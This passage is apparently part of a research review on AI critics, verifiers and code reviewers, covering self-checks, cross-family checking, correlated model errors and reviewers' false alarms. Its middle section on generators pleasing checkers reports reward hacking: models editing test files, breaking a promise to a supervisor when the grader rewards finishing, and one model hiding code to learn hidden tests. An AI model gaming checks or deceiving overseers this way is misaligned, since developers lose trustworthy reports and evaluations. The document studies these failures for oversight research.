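Developers can also train a useful critic without rewarding it for results. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 comment on the work of coding agents, then trained small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate its comments. The critic checks an agent's progress every five or ten steps, points out errors such as repeating a failed command, and suggests a direction. It doesn't write code.

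Through imitation, the small critic learned to recognise errors better than it learned to give advice. An AI judge rated 67% of Claude's critiques as both correct and specific, but only 29% of the small critic's. Most of the small critic's other critiques pointed in the right direction but were too vague. Gandhi and colleagues therefore had the 4-billion-parameter critic write ten critiques at a time. An AI judge picked the best and the worst, and further training made the critic favour critiques like the best ones.

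With the trained critics, six coding agents each solved a larger share of real GitHub issues, with gains of 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. GLM-4.7-Flash gained the most, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gained 14.4 points. One agent's cost fell from $0.07 to $0.03 per task because it needed fewer steps. The critics were trained on other issues from the same software projects as the test, which may have helped. On a test in seven other programming languages, the gains were only 2.6 to 3.6 points.

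These gains aren't directly comparable with CTRL's or ExecuCritic's, since the tasks and models differ and this critic intervenes while the agent is still working. But they show that a small model can improve the work of a much larger one. The approach requires a stronger model to learn from, so it can't by itself produce a critic better than all existing ones. Neither the example critiques nor the preferences depended on whether the agent solved the task, so the critic could have learned any mistakes that Claude and the AI judge shared.

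### Generators that learn to please the checker

Rewarding a generator based on a checker's verdicts also changes which mistakes the generator makes. Suppose 10% of a generator's answers contain a fault that the checker catches 90% of the time, and another 10% contain a fault that it catches only 10% of the time. The checker then catches 50% of the faulty answers overall. Training quickly discourages the first kind of fault, because answers containing it usually go unrewarded, but has little effect on the second. If the first kind falls to 1% of answers and the second stays at 10%, the generator makes fewer mistakes, but the unchanged checker catches only about 17% of them.

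This problem doesn't require the generator to know anything about the checker, but it gets worse if the generator learns to produce faults that the checker misses, because they earn more. For example, the reward for Shao and colleagues' proof generator gives 76% of the weight to the verifier's score for the proof and 24% to the generator's own assessment, which has to match that score. If the generator writes a fatally flawed proof and the verifier catches the flaw, describing it accurately earns 0.24 and presenting the proof as perfect earns nothing. If the verifier misses the flaw, describing it earns 0.76 and presenting the proof as perfect earns 1. Honesty therefore earns more on average only if the verifier catches such flaws more than half the time.

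*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training makes models care more about what their grader rewards. This is hard to see in ordinary behaviour, because if the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to please the grader will act the same way as one that tries to help users.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. For a coding style *f*, the measure is

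$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - \text{rate}_f(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. The researchers also tested cases where the grader conflicted with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.

They applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average, the later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences among users, leadership and the law changed much less. The clearest example involved honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

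| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late version had already broken the promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't cause the cheating. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the model much more honest, but this also suggests that its honesty depended on what it thought would earn a reward.

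Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose behaviour they already knew. Two were models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the test files. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the one based on GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for the one based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. The method was less reliable for a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests.

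The study covers one training run and mostly short tasks, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The grader in the documents is an automatic program that scores code, not an AI critic. I expect the same incentive with an AI critic, but this experiment doesn't measure it.

The Redwood models also show that a reward based on tests can be exploited even though no one has to be persuaded. A generator that can edit the tests can pass them without solving the task. Even if it can't edit them, it may look for ways around them. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

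DeepSeekMath-V2 and ExecuCritic retrain the checker on the generator's latest work, which lets it learn about new kinds of error, provided something else can label them correctly. OpenAI keeps the checker it uses in training separate from the reviewer it gives to developers. A model developer can also hold back some tests or human judgments that never affect the reward. If the generator's score from the checker keeps rising while its results on the held-back measures stay flat, it is probably learning to score well with the checker without doing better work.

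## Controlled tests: the same model, a related one or an unrelated one as checker

In the Bun project, the code's author and reviewers were all copies of Claude. Adding another company's model means another contract and more set-up, but most experiments suggest that a different model helps, mainly because models tend to accept their own mistakes. A checker's accuracy may matter more than which company made it, though, and in one large study the benefit of using models from different families almost disappeared.

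### How much an approval is worth

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checks, same-family checks and cross-family checks on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku and school mathematics to graduate-level science questions. They used 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. One model answered a question, and a checker, acting as a teacher marking a student's work, reasoned about the answer and judged it correct or incorrect. The main comparison covers the 21 models that had been trained to follow instructions or to reason.

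Suppose the generator keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. What matters then is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Lu and colleagues call this share precision, though it describes the checker's approvals and not, as elsewhere in this report, its complaints. Their measure, *verifier gain*, is this share minus the generator's own accuracy. If the generator is right with probability *a*, and the checker accepts a share *T* of correct answers and a share *F* of wrong ones, then

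$$\text{gain} = \frac{aT}{aT+(1-a)F} - a$$

If a generator is right 80% of the time, a checker that accepts every answer judges 80% of them correctly. A checker that rejects every wrong answer and a quarter of the correct ones also judges 80% correctly, but its gain is 20 points, while the first checker's is zero.

The measure does not count rejected good work against a checker, because the generator can always try again. It can also overstate how much retrying helps. If a generator always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, a checker that accepts all the correct answers and a fifth of the wrong ones has a gain of 33 points. Retrying will still never produce a new correct answer. Gain is probably best read as how much more you can trust an answer once the checker has accepted it. It does seem to work for ranking checkers. When Lu and colleagues let generators make up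 to ten attempts in 144 pairings, the pairs with a larger calculated gain also tended to improve more in practice.

Cross-family checks produced the largest gains on average, and self-checks the smallest. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and related models, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Even among cross-family pairs, gains were smaller when the two models wrote similar solutions.

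Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for questions of fact. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, but checking a fact about chemistry mostly requires knowing the fact.

### Why self-checks gained so little

The newer reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, while the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models still benefited. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models already check themselves while they solve a problem, so a second check finds little. They found at least one phrase such as "let me check" or "that's wrong" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the two older families.

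This is plausible, but the search counts phrases, not successful checks, and four families are too few to rule out other differences between old and new models. A before-and-after comparison of Qwen models gives it some support. Reasoning training made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers and better at checking other families. (In that comparison, "other families" included the untrained versions of the same models.)

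Another problem with the family labels is that some pairs counted as cross-family are fairly closely related. The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. The measured advantage of unrelated checkers is therefore probably too small.

More seriously, the comparison could overstate the advantage because the generators differ in strength. When a strong model checks itself, it checks a strong model's answers, but its cross-family average also includes answers from weak models, such as a Llama with 1 billion parameters. Weak generators have more room to improve, whereas one that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points. Weak models' mistakes may also be easier to spot.

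### Strong models make less obvious mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that wrong answers from stronger models are harder for a checker to catch. They had 14 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o check one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Even when they compared the models fairly, using only problems that every model being checked had got wrong at least once, the share of wrong answers rejected dropped steeply as those models improved. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is related to this checker, which may have made the drop larger, but nearly all the checkers showed the same trend.

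Weak models often contradict themselves or make arithmetic errors that a reader can spot. A strong model might overlook one case at the start and then reason correctly from there, so each later step looks fine. An AI judge found fewer surface errors in stronger models' solutions. The checker is then left with errors of omission, which are harder to find.

The checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which works if they can solve it. On hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the cases where it wrongly rejected an answer. Better solvers were generally better checkers, but on the hardest problems being a better solver made little difference. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a checker than the small Qwen2.5-7B.

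A weak generator can therefore get close to a stronger one when both have a good checker. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

### Do models go easy on their own mistakes?

Testing whether a model is lenient because the work is its own requires every checker to judge the same wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small open models that answer questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows. Each model judged the wrong answers of all six in a fresh session that didn't reveal which model had written the answer, for a total of 122,364 judgments.

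When checking their own answers, the models accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average. This could be only because they accept nearly anything, so the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for how lenient each checker was in general and how convincing each generator's errors were. After these adjustments, all six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept roughly 70% to 90% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

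The models also favoured their own correct answers, so part of this leniency is a general preference for their own work. On a set of 1,200 answers, half of them correct, the preference was on average 7 points stronger for wrong answers. Without one model, Gemma 4, the difference falls to about 3 points, and two of the other five models showed a stronger preference for their correct answers. There is strong evidence that models are lenient towards their own errors, but much weaker evidence that they favour their own wrong answers more than their own correct ones.

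A model doesn't have to recognise its own work for this to happen. When Jin and colleagues had the models solve questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 76% of the new answers repeated the old error or were compatible with it, and only 8% were correct. The models apparently misread the same image in the same way twice. Hiding the first answer from the checker therefore did little good.

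Asking a narrower question helped more. In MirageCheck, the model answers the question afresh and turns any conflict with the accepted answer into a specific question about the image. A fresh session answers that question without seeing either answer, and the accepted answer stands only if the observation supports it. In a comparison of methods, this reduced the share of wrong answers that the models accepted from 73% to 40%. The results imply that it also reduced the share of correct answers they accepted, from 84% to about 62%. The check therefore separates correct answers from wrong ones better than before, but still poorly.

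Self-checks can lower accuracy if the model acts on them. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% after the models used ordinary self-checks to revise their answers over five rounds. With MirageCheck, it stayed at about 41%.

In software, a fresh session does seem to remove one source of leniency. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrote patches for real software issues and rated their correctness from 0 to 10. They rated their own patches higher than identical patches that the researchers attributed to other models. A reviewer that doesn't know who wrote a patch can't favour it for that reason. But the medical models didn't know either, and they still accepted their own errors more often.

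### Different companies, same wrong answers

A model from another company may make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed published answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

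Two models can share wrong answers more often than random picking would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the figures, since two models that both gave the true answer would count as sharing an error. Still, some of the overlap is hard to explain this way. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. Using one to check the other would have provided almost no independent check.

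More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On the four-option leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. On the other leaderboard, sharing a developer and an architecture mattered more than accuracy.

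Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for the fact that two accurate models often agree simply because both are right:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

In a simplified version of the measure, two independent models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 81% of them. If they actually agree on 88%, κ is about 0.36. The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. κ was higher for more capable models.

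They also found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller, related Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model did better, with 51% correct against 41%. Across nine judges, the link between similarity and marks remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, this can happen when a judge compares answers with its own, because it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself and reject a correct one that it would have missed.

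A pair of better models can let fewer errors through even if their errors are more correlated. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.2. By the formula for false agreement, both accept 7.2% of the claims. If their successors each accept only 5%, but with a correlation of 0.6, false agreement falls to 3.1%. However, the second model now rejects only 38% of the false claims that the first accepts, down from 64%.

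### When neither model is the author

Gorbett and colleagues directly tested the case for mixing model families. They gave fixed claims from five datasets, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", to 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim.

The figures for families come not from the models' written answers but from readouts of their internal activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes a text. The researchers trained two kinds of simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether a claim was true: a logistic regression and a mass-mean readout, which relies on the difference between the average activations for true and false claims.

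| Readout | Pair of models | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Mixing model families made errors less correlated under both readouts. But false agreement fell by less than a point under one readout and rose slightly under the other.

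One reason is that two of the five families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in cross-family pairs, which made these pairs look worse. With the logistic readout, leaving them out removes the rise (8.4% in both kinds of pair) but doesn't produce an improvement, and the mass-mean figures stay at 9.8% and 8.9%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs and datasets, so knowing that two models come from different families is of very little help in predicting how many false claims will get past both.

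Written answers were worse overall. After the researchers adjusted the models' yes-or-no answers to accept claims as often as the mass-mean readout did, false agreement was 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the readout. The readout did better almost entirely because it was more accurate, since its errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

Teams usually have no answer key for the work they want to check, but they can still detect some shared errors. If two models both accept that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and also that it is smaller, at least one of their shared answers must be wrong. Counting such contradictions gives a minimum for false agreement, but it can be very low because two models can accept the same false statement without contradicting themselves. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements accepted in both of a typical pair's adjusted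 answers were false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false.

### Accuracy or difference?

Lu and colleagues and Gorbett and colleagues seem to disagree about whether to use an unrelated checker, but they tested different things. Lu and colleagues' checkers read another model's attempt at a problem, or sometimes their own. A persuasive but faulty argument is most likely to fool a checker that reasons in the same way as the argument's author. Gorbett and colleagues' models judged a claim that came with no author or argument, and they had no chance to reason first. Gorbett and colleagues leave it to future work to test how models judge another model's output.

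Their study also has no self-checks, where Lu and colleagues found the clearest disadvantage. The only comparison the two studies share is between related and unrelated models. Lu and colleagues found a smaller gap there, which differences between generators may partly explain.

Accuracy is the other part of the explanation. With the mass-mean readout and the single-model families left out, models accepted about 21% of false claims, and pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.364 to 0.295. By the formula, a team could reduce false agreement by roughly as much if it kept a related checker and lowered that checker's error rate from 21% to 17.5%. That is a fairly modest improvement, and newer models often improve by more.

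An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers provides different evidence for using a second model. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read the first one's answer and measured how improbable the words were according to the second model. For example, a Llama model answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen model gave that year a low probability. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, this measure ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing.

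A large related model could also do this job. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model scored 84% when checking answers from Qwen's half-billion-parameter model, and 79% when checking those from an unrelated 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On trivia questions, the answering model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better signal.

### Tests with stronger models

Most of the models in these studies are open and much smaller than today's best, so the trends may not hold for current systems, which reason for longer and can run the code they are checking. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that self-checks become less useful as models get better at reasoning. But a checker that runs a test gets new evidence, even if it wrote the code itself.

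The few direct comparisons with larger models have had mixed results. *RubricRefine* (2026) tested a method in which a checker writes a list of criteria for a task that involves software tools, scores the generator's plan against them and asks for repairs before anything runs. With GPT-4.1 as the generator, the success rate was 85.2% when GPT-4.1 also did the checking and 86.1% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The Claude figure comes from only three trials, so the test could have missed a real difference of a few points in either direction. Detailed criteria may also help a model catch some of the errors it would miss by just rereading its own work.

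*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested whether DeepSeek-V3.2 or a panel of models from other families was better at choosing among several answers that DeepSeek had written to each question. The panel did better on all seven benchmarks. The paper concludes that a model can't judge its own candidates, but the experiment changed both the judge's model family and the number of judges, so some of the panel's advantage may come from having more judges.

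The case for using the same model as checker depends on giving it something new to work with. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways to do that. The checker can compare several attempts at the same task and investigate where they conflict. It can focus on one claim and look up a source or do a calculation that the generator skipped. It can also follow written checks based on earlier failures, which may reveal a requirement that every attempt left out. Like MirageCheck, these methods replace "is this right?" with a question that has a more definite answer. Comparing attempts can't expose an error that they all share, so the checker also needs to test claims on which they agree.

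### Where another family helps most

Mixing model families seems more clearly worthwhile when a team uses a panel of checkers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, built from different combinations of models and prompts, to check product labels in online shops. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. The panel beat every individual judge, but by the formula for correlated voters, its 21 votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel helped much less than adding a model from a new family.

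At a correlation of 0.53, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.9 independent votes. Mixing model families lowers the correlation to 0.34, which raises that limit to 2.9.

Stronger judges have this problem too. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were frontier models, but together they were worth only about two votes. Their task was to decide how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none. The correlation between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so a team that measures how much the judges' errors overlap on its own work can choose a much better pair than one that goes by company name.

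## Controlled tests: repairs, false alarms and damage

A checker that rewrites code is useful only if it repairs more than it damages.

### Two models, six arrangements

Xiang and colleagues counted both repairs and regressions on 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, all newer than the training data of the two models tested. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ("Claude") and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the coding tool Codex ("Codex"), each wrote a draft for every problem. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's without running any code, and the researchers used hidden tests to check whether the final programs worked. A repair is a failing draft that passed after review, and a regression is a passing draft that failed after review.

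| Writer | Reviewer | Passed | Repairs | Regressions | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | none | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Claude | none | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

Both reviewers improved Codex's drafts, but Codex made Claude's drafts worse. All three effects are statistically significant, though the last only barely. Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review Codex and not the reverse. They add that anyone free to choose the writer should use Claude alone. It solved two more problems than the Codex–Claude pair at about half the cost, and no arrangement with a reviewer did better.

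The direct comparison between the two mixed orders is weaker evidence than the recommendation implies. On 13 problems, only the order with Claude as reviewer produced a working program, and on five, only the reverse order did. The p-value, adjusted for the number of comparisons, is 0.14, so the difference could be due to chance.

Pass rates also seem to depend more on which model finished the program than on which wrote the draft. They were 89.7% and 91.4% when Claude went last, and 84.5% and 82.8% when Codex did. Claude might have done just as well without Codex's drafts, since it solves 91.4% of the problems when it starts from scratch. Claude may simply be better at these problems, so the 18-point gain doesn't show that it is good at finding Codex's mistakes.

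At least one of the repairs fixed the formatting rather than the program's logic. Codex had wrapped a solution in the marks that set off code in a chat message, so the test system couldn't read it until Claude removed them. Xiang and colleagues don't report how many of Codex's 33 failures were like this. If ten otherwise correct programs (a number invented for illustration) had failed this way, Codex's true solve rate without review would be about 80%, and the gain from its self-review would shrink from 13 percentage points to about 4.

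Other edits were more substantial. In one of its own drafts, Codex had deleted values from a segment tree, a structure that stores summaries of stretches of a list so that a program can update them quickly. When it reviewed the draft, it restored the values and changed nothing else, and the program passed. On another problem, Claude had written a working solution that found the median of a moving window of numbers by keeping them in a sorted list, where the median is in the middle. Codex replaced it with one based on heaps, which give quick access only to the smallest or largest item, and the new version failed.

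From cases like these, Xiang and colleagues suspect that Codex tends to start over when it is unsure, while Claude repairs one detail, but they didn't count rewrites. Their prompt probably encouraged rewriting, because it asked the model to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and required a final program every time.

The quality of the drafts matters at least as much as the reviewer's behavior. If a reviewer repairs a share *a* of the failing drafts and breaks a share *b* of the working ones, it does net harm when the writer's own success rate is above a break-even point of *a*/(*a* + *b*), the same ratio that limited CTRL's repeated reviews. Claude repaired 79% of Codex's failing drafts and broke 6% of the working ones, so its break-even point is about 93%. Codex repaired 30% of Claude's failing drafts and broke 12% of the working ones, so its break-even point is about 71%, though this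 figure is very rough because only ten of Claude's drafts failed. As writers improve, a reviewer has to break a much smaller share of working drafts to avoid doing net harm.

A useful review can still be cheap. Each additional problem solved cost about $1.40 when Claude reviewed Codex and $0.95 when Codex reviewed itself. But programming contests have exact requirements and small programs, so neither figure is a good guide to the cost of reviewing a change to a large codebase.

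### Rejecting correct code

Reviewers that don't rewrite anything can still waste time by rejecting good work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on short Python programs, each in a correct and a faulty version. The models were asked whether each program met a written requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program.

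Longer prompts made both models reject more correct programs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 43 correct programs when it only had to say yes or no, and 120 when it also had to explain and fix them. It accepted four faulty programs under the short prompt and none under the longer ones. The share of correct programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected rose from 26% to 36%.

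Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons models gave for 4,190 wrongful rejections. In 48%, the model made a broad claim that the logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. The models rarely complained about style or speed, and instead reported bugs that apparently didn't exist.

Some of those bugs were real. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study on six newer models, using the original programs and prompts. For one of the three benchmarks, MBPP, the released tests had never run, because the code put the checks inside a function that it never called. Every MBPP program that loaded had therefore passed, including 252 faulty ones. When Farrag ran the checks, 26 of the 533 supposedly correct programs failed. The 533 also included only 91 different programs, most of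 them counted several times.

Even working tests can contain mistakes. In one MBPP task, the program must find the smallest *n* for which a given number divides *n*!. The task's example lists 4 as the answer for 5, but 5 doesn't divide 4!, which is 24. The "correct" program also returns 6 for an input of 7, but 7 doesn't divide 6!, which is 720. A model that rejected this program was right, but Jin and Chen's scoring would have counted the rejection as a false alarm.

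Farrag ran the programs against stronger tests and then compared disputed ones with their written requirements. Each step lowered the share of correct programs that models appeared to reject:

| Models and answer key | Yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original key | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original key | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
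| Farrag's six models, disputed programs checked | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The drop between the first two rows probably comes mostly from better models, though the settings changed too. The last two rows also include Java programs. The last row may make the reviewers look slightly better than they are, because Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in programs that at least one model had rejected. Defective programs that every model accepted could still be in the "correct" group.

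Jin and Chen's main finding still holds, though the effect is smaller. When the stronger tests decided which programs were correct, all six newer models rejected correct programs more often if they also had to explain and repair. But the explanations and repairs are often useful. In one faulty program for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, Claude Haiku 5.5 traced the calculation for 35 and 21, showed that it would repeat the same step forever, and moved the remainder to the right place. Of the models' fixes for faulty programs they had correctly rejected, 93% passed the tests. AI judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted fault.

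If ten of 100 programs are faulty, either prompt catches about 9.9 of them at the rates in the table's last row. The longer prompt rejects 5.3 correct programs, compared with 3.3 for the shorter one, but it also supplies about nine working repairs. A developer who reads each complaint before acting would probably find the repairs worth the extra false alarms.

A system that applied every fix automatically would face the same problem as Xiang and colleagues' reviewers. When Farrag's models tried to repair programs that showed no defect even after the extra checks, 29% of the new versions failed the tests or didn't run. If ten programs in 100 were faulty, automatic fixing would repair about nine and break about 1.5. If only one were faulty, it would repair 0.9 and break 1.7.

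Letting a reviewer run code doesn't necessarily prevent false alarms either. In a small extra test, a Codex agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra could run Python but still rejected 26 of 143 HumanEval programs that had passed the stronger tests. Some of the 26 may have had real defects. The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only the replacement it had written, not the program under review.

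### When the expert is wrong

A later round of checks found defects in 39 programs that had been counted as correct, and Farrag's models had already named the fault in 29 of them. Expert answers in physics have also turned out to be wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations, with answers, from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers were first counted as errors because they differed from the experts'. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle mistakes, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

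A checker that compared Astra's work with the original solutions would have raised several false alarms, and a developer who used those solutions to reward a model would have trained it towards wrong answers. The experts noticed the errors in the solutions because Astra's answers differed from theirs, and nobody would have had a reason to check if Astra had made the same mistakes.

As AI reviewers improve, a larger share of their apparent errors in tests are really errors in the answer key. A measured false alarm rate of 5% means little if 5% of the items marked correct are actually wrong. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of historical bugs, has GPT-5.6 Terra try to disprove every bug on its list. The model may remove a bug only if it cites evidence, and the developers' description of the fix doesn't count as evidence. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't add bugs that are missing from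 the list.

### Bugs from real pull requests

Real code changes are a harder test because a reviewer has to work out how a few lines affect the rest of a program, and because nobody knows every bug in the changes. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built CRBugBench, the most informative benchmark so far, from bugs that developers had fixed.

Some of these bugs came from review discussions in which a person had pointed out a problem and the author had fixed it. To find others that reviewers had missed, the researchers started with later bug fixes and used the version history to find which pull request had last changed the repaired lines. This method can identify the wrong change, such as one that only moved the code, so they used an AI model to filter out doubtful cases. They then checked 40 bugs themselves and judged that 37 were real and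 that a reviewer could have found them.

The result was 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. The reviewing model got the code as it stood at the time, without the later history or internet access, and nobody told it that there was a bug. It ranked its findings by severity, and three AI judges decided by majority vote whether any finding described the known bug.

Claude Opus 5 did best. Its top five findings included 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. Averaged over the two groups, the results for three of the ten models were:

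| Model | Known bug is its first finding | Known bug is in its top five | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 48% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 57% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 72% | 6.3 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the rise from 48% to 72% between Claude models five months of development apart. Much of that rise came from longer lists of findings. Opus 4.6 usually reported two or three problems, so it rarely filled all five places. If only the first finding counts, the improvement is 6 percentage points, not 24. Some of the additional findings were real bugs, but a developer has to read them all, and CRBugBench doesn't measure how many are false.

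They also report that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best model 72%, and both together 82%. The 50% follows from how they built the benchmark, because reviewers had already caught half the bugs in it. The 82% is that half plus the 64% of the other half that the model caught. The model did find many bugs that people missed, but the gain from adding it to human review would change with a different mix of bugs. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has ever noticed.

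On 800 further tasks from two large private codebases at one company, recall fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in these tasks were visible from the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, but Yang and colleagues calculate that this difference explains only a fifth of the gap in recall. The private code was certainly not in the models' training data, whereas much of the public code may have been, perhaps with the later fixes. Memorization could therefore account for some of the better results on public projects, though the researchers didn't measure how much.

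The models opened the file with the bug in 96% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56%. In one change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both described what it was meant to do. Telling a reviewer the purpose of a change helps it notice when the code does something else, but only if the reviewer doesn't take the author's description as proof of what the code does.

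Adding reviewers improved recall only slightly. With GPT-5.6 Sol, pooling three separate reviews raised recall in the top five findings from 57% to 61% and more than tripled the cost. Pooling reviews from three different models gave 60%, so mixing models didn't help here. Asking one GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer for a more comprehensive list gave 63% and cost slightly less than the standard review.

### How many comments are worth reading

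Studies that measure precision disagree widely, mainly because they define a good comment differently. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced known bugs back to 174 pull requests and had AI judges rate every comment. A comment counted as useful if it found the known bug or made any other valid suggestion, even about style. By this measure, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8% of the known bugs. A team that judged the tool by how sensible its comments sounded would not have noticed how many bugs it missed.

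The best systems in that study found about a third of the bugs, far below the 72% in CRBugBench. The difference is probably due to the study's older models and harder bugs, all of which had already got past human review. GPT-5 mini, the only model in both studies, found 34% of the bugs in Pereira and colleagues' test, using the better of two set-ups, and 33% of the missed bugs in CRBugBench.

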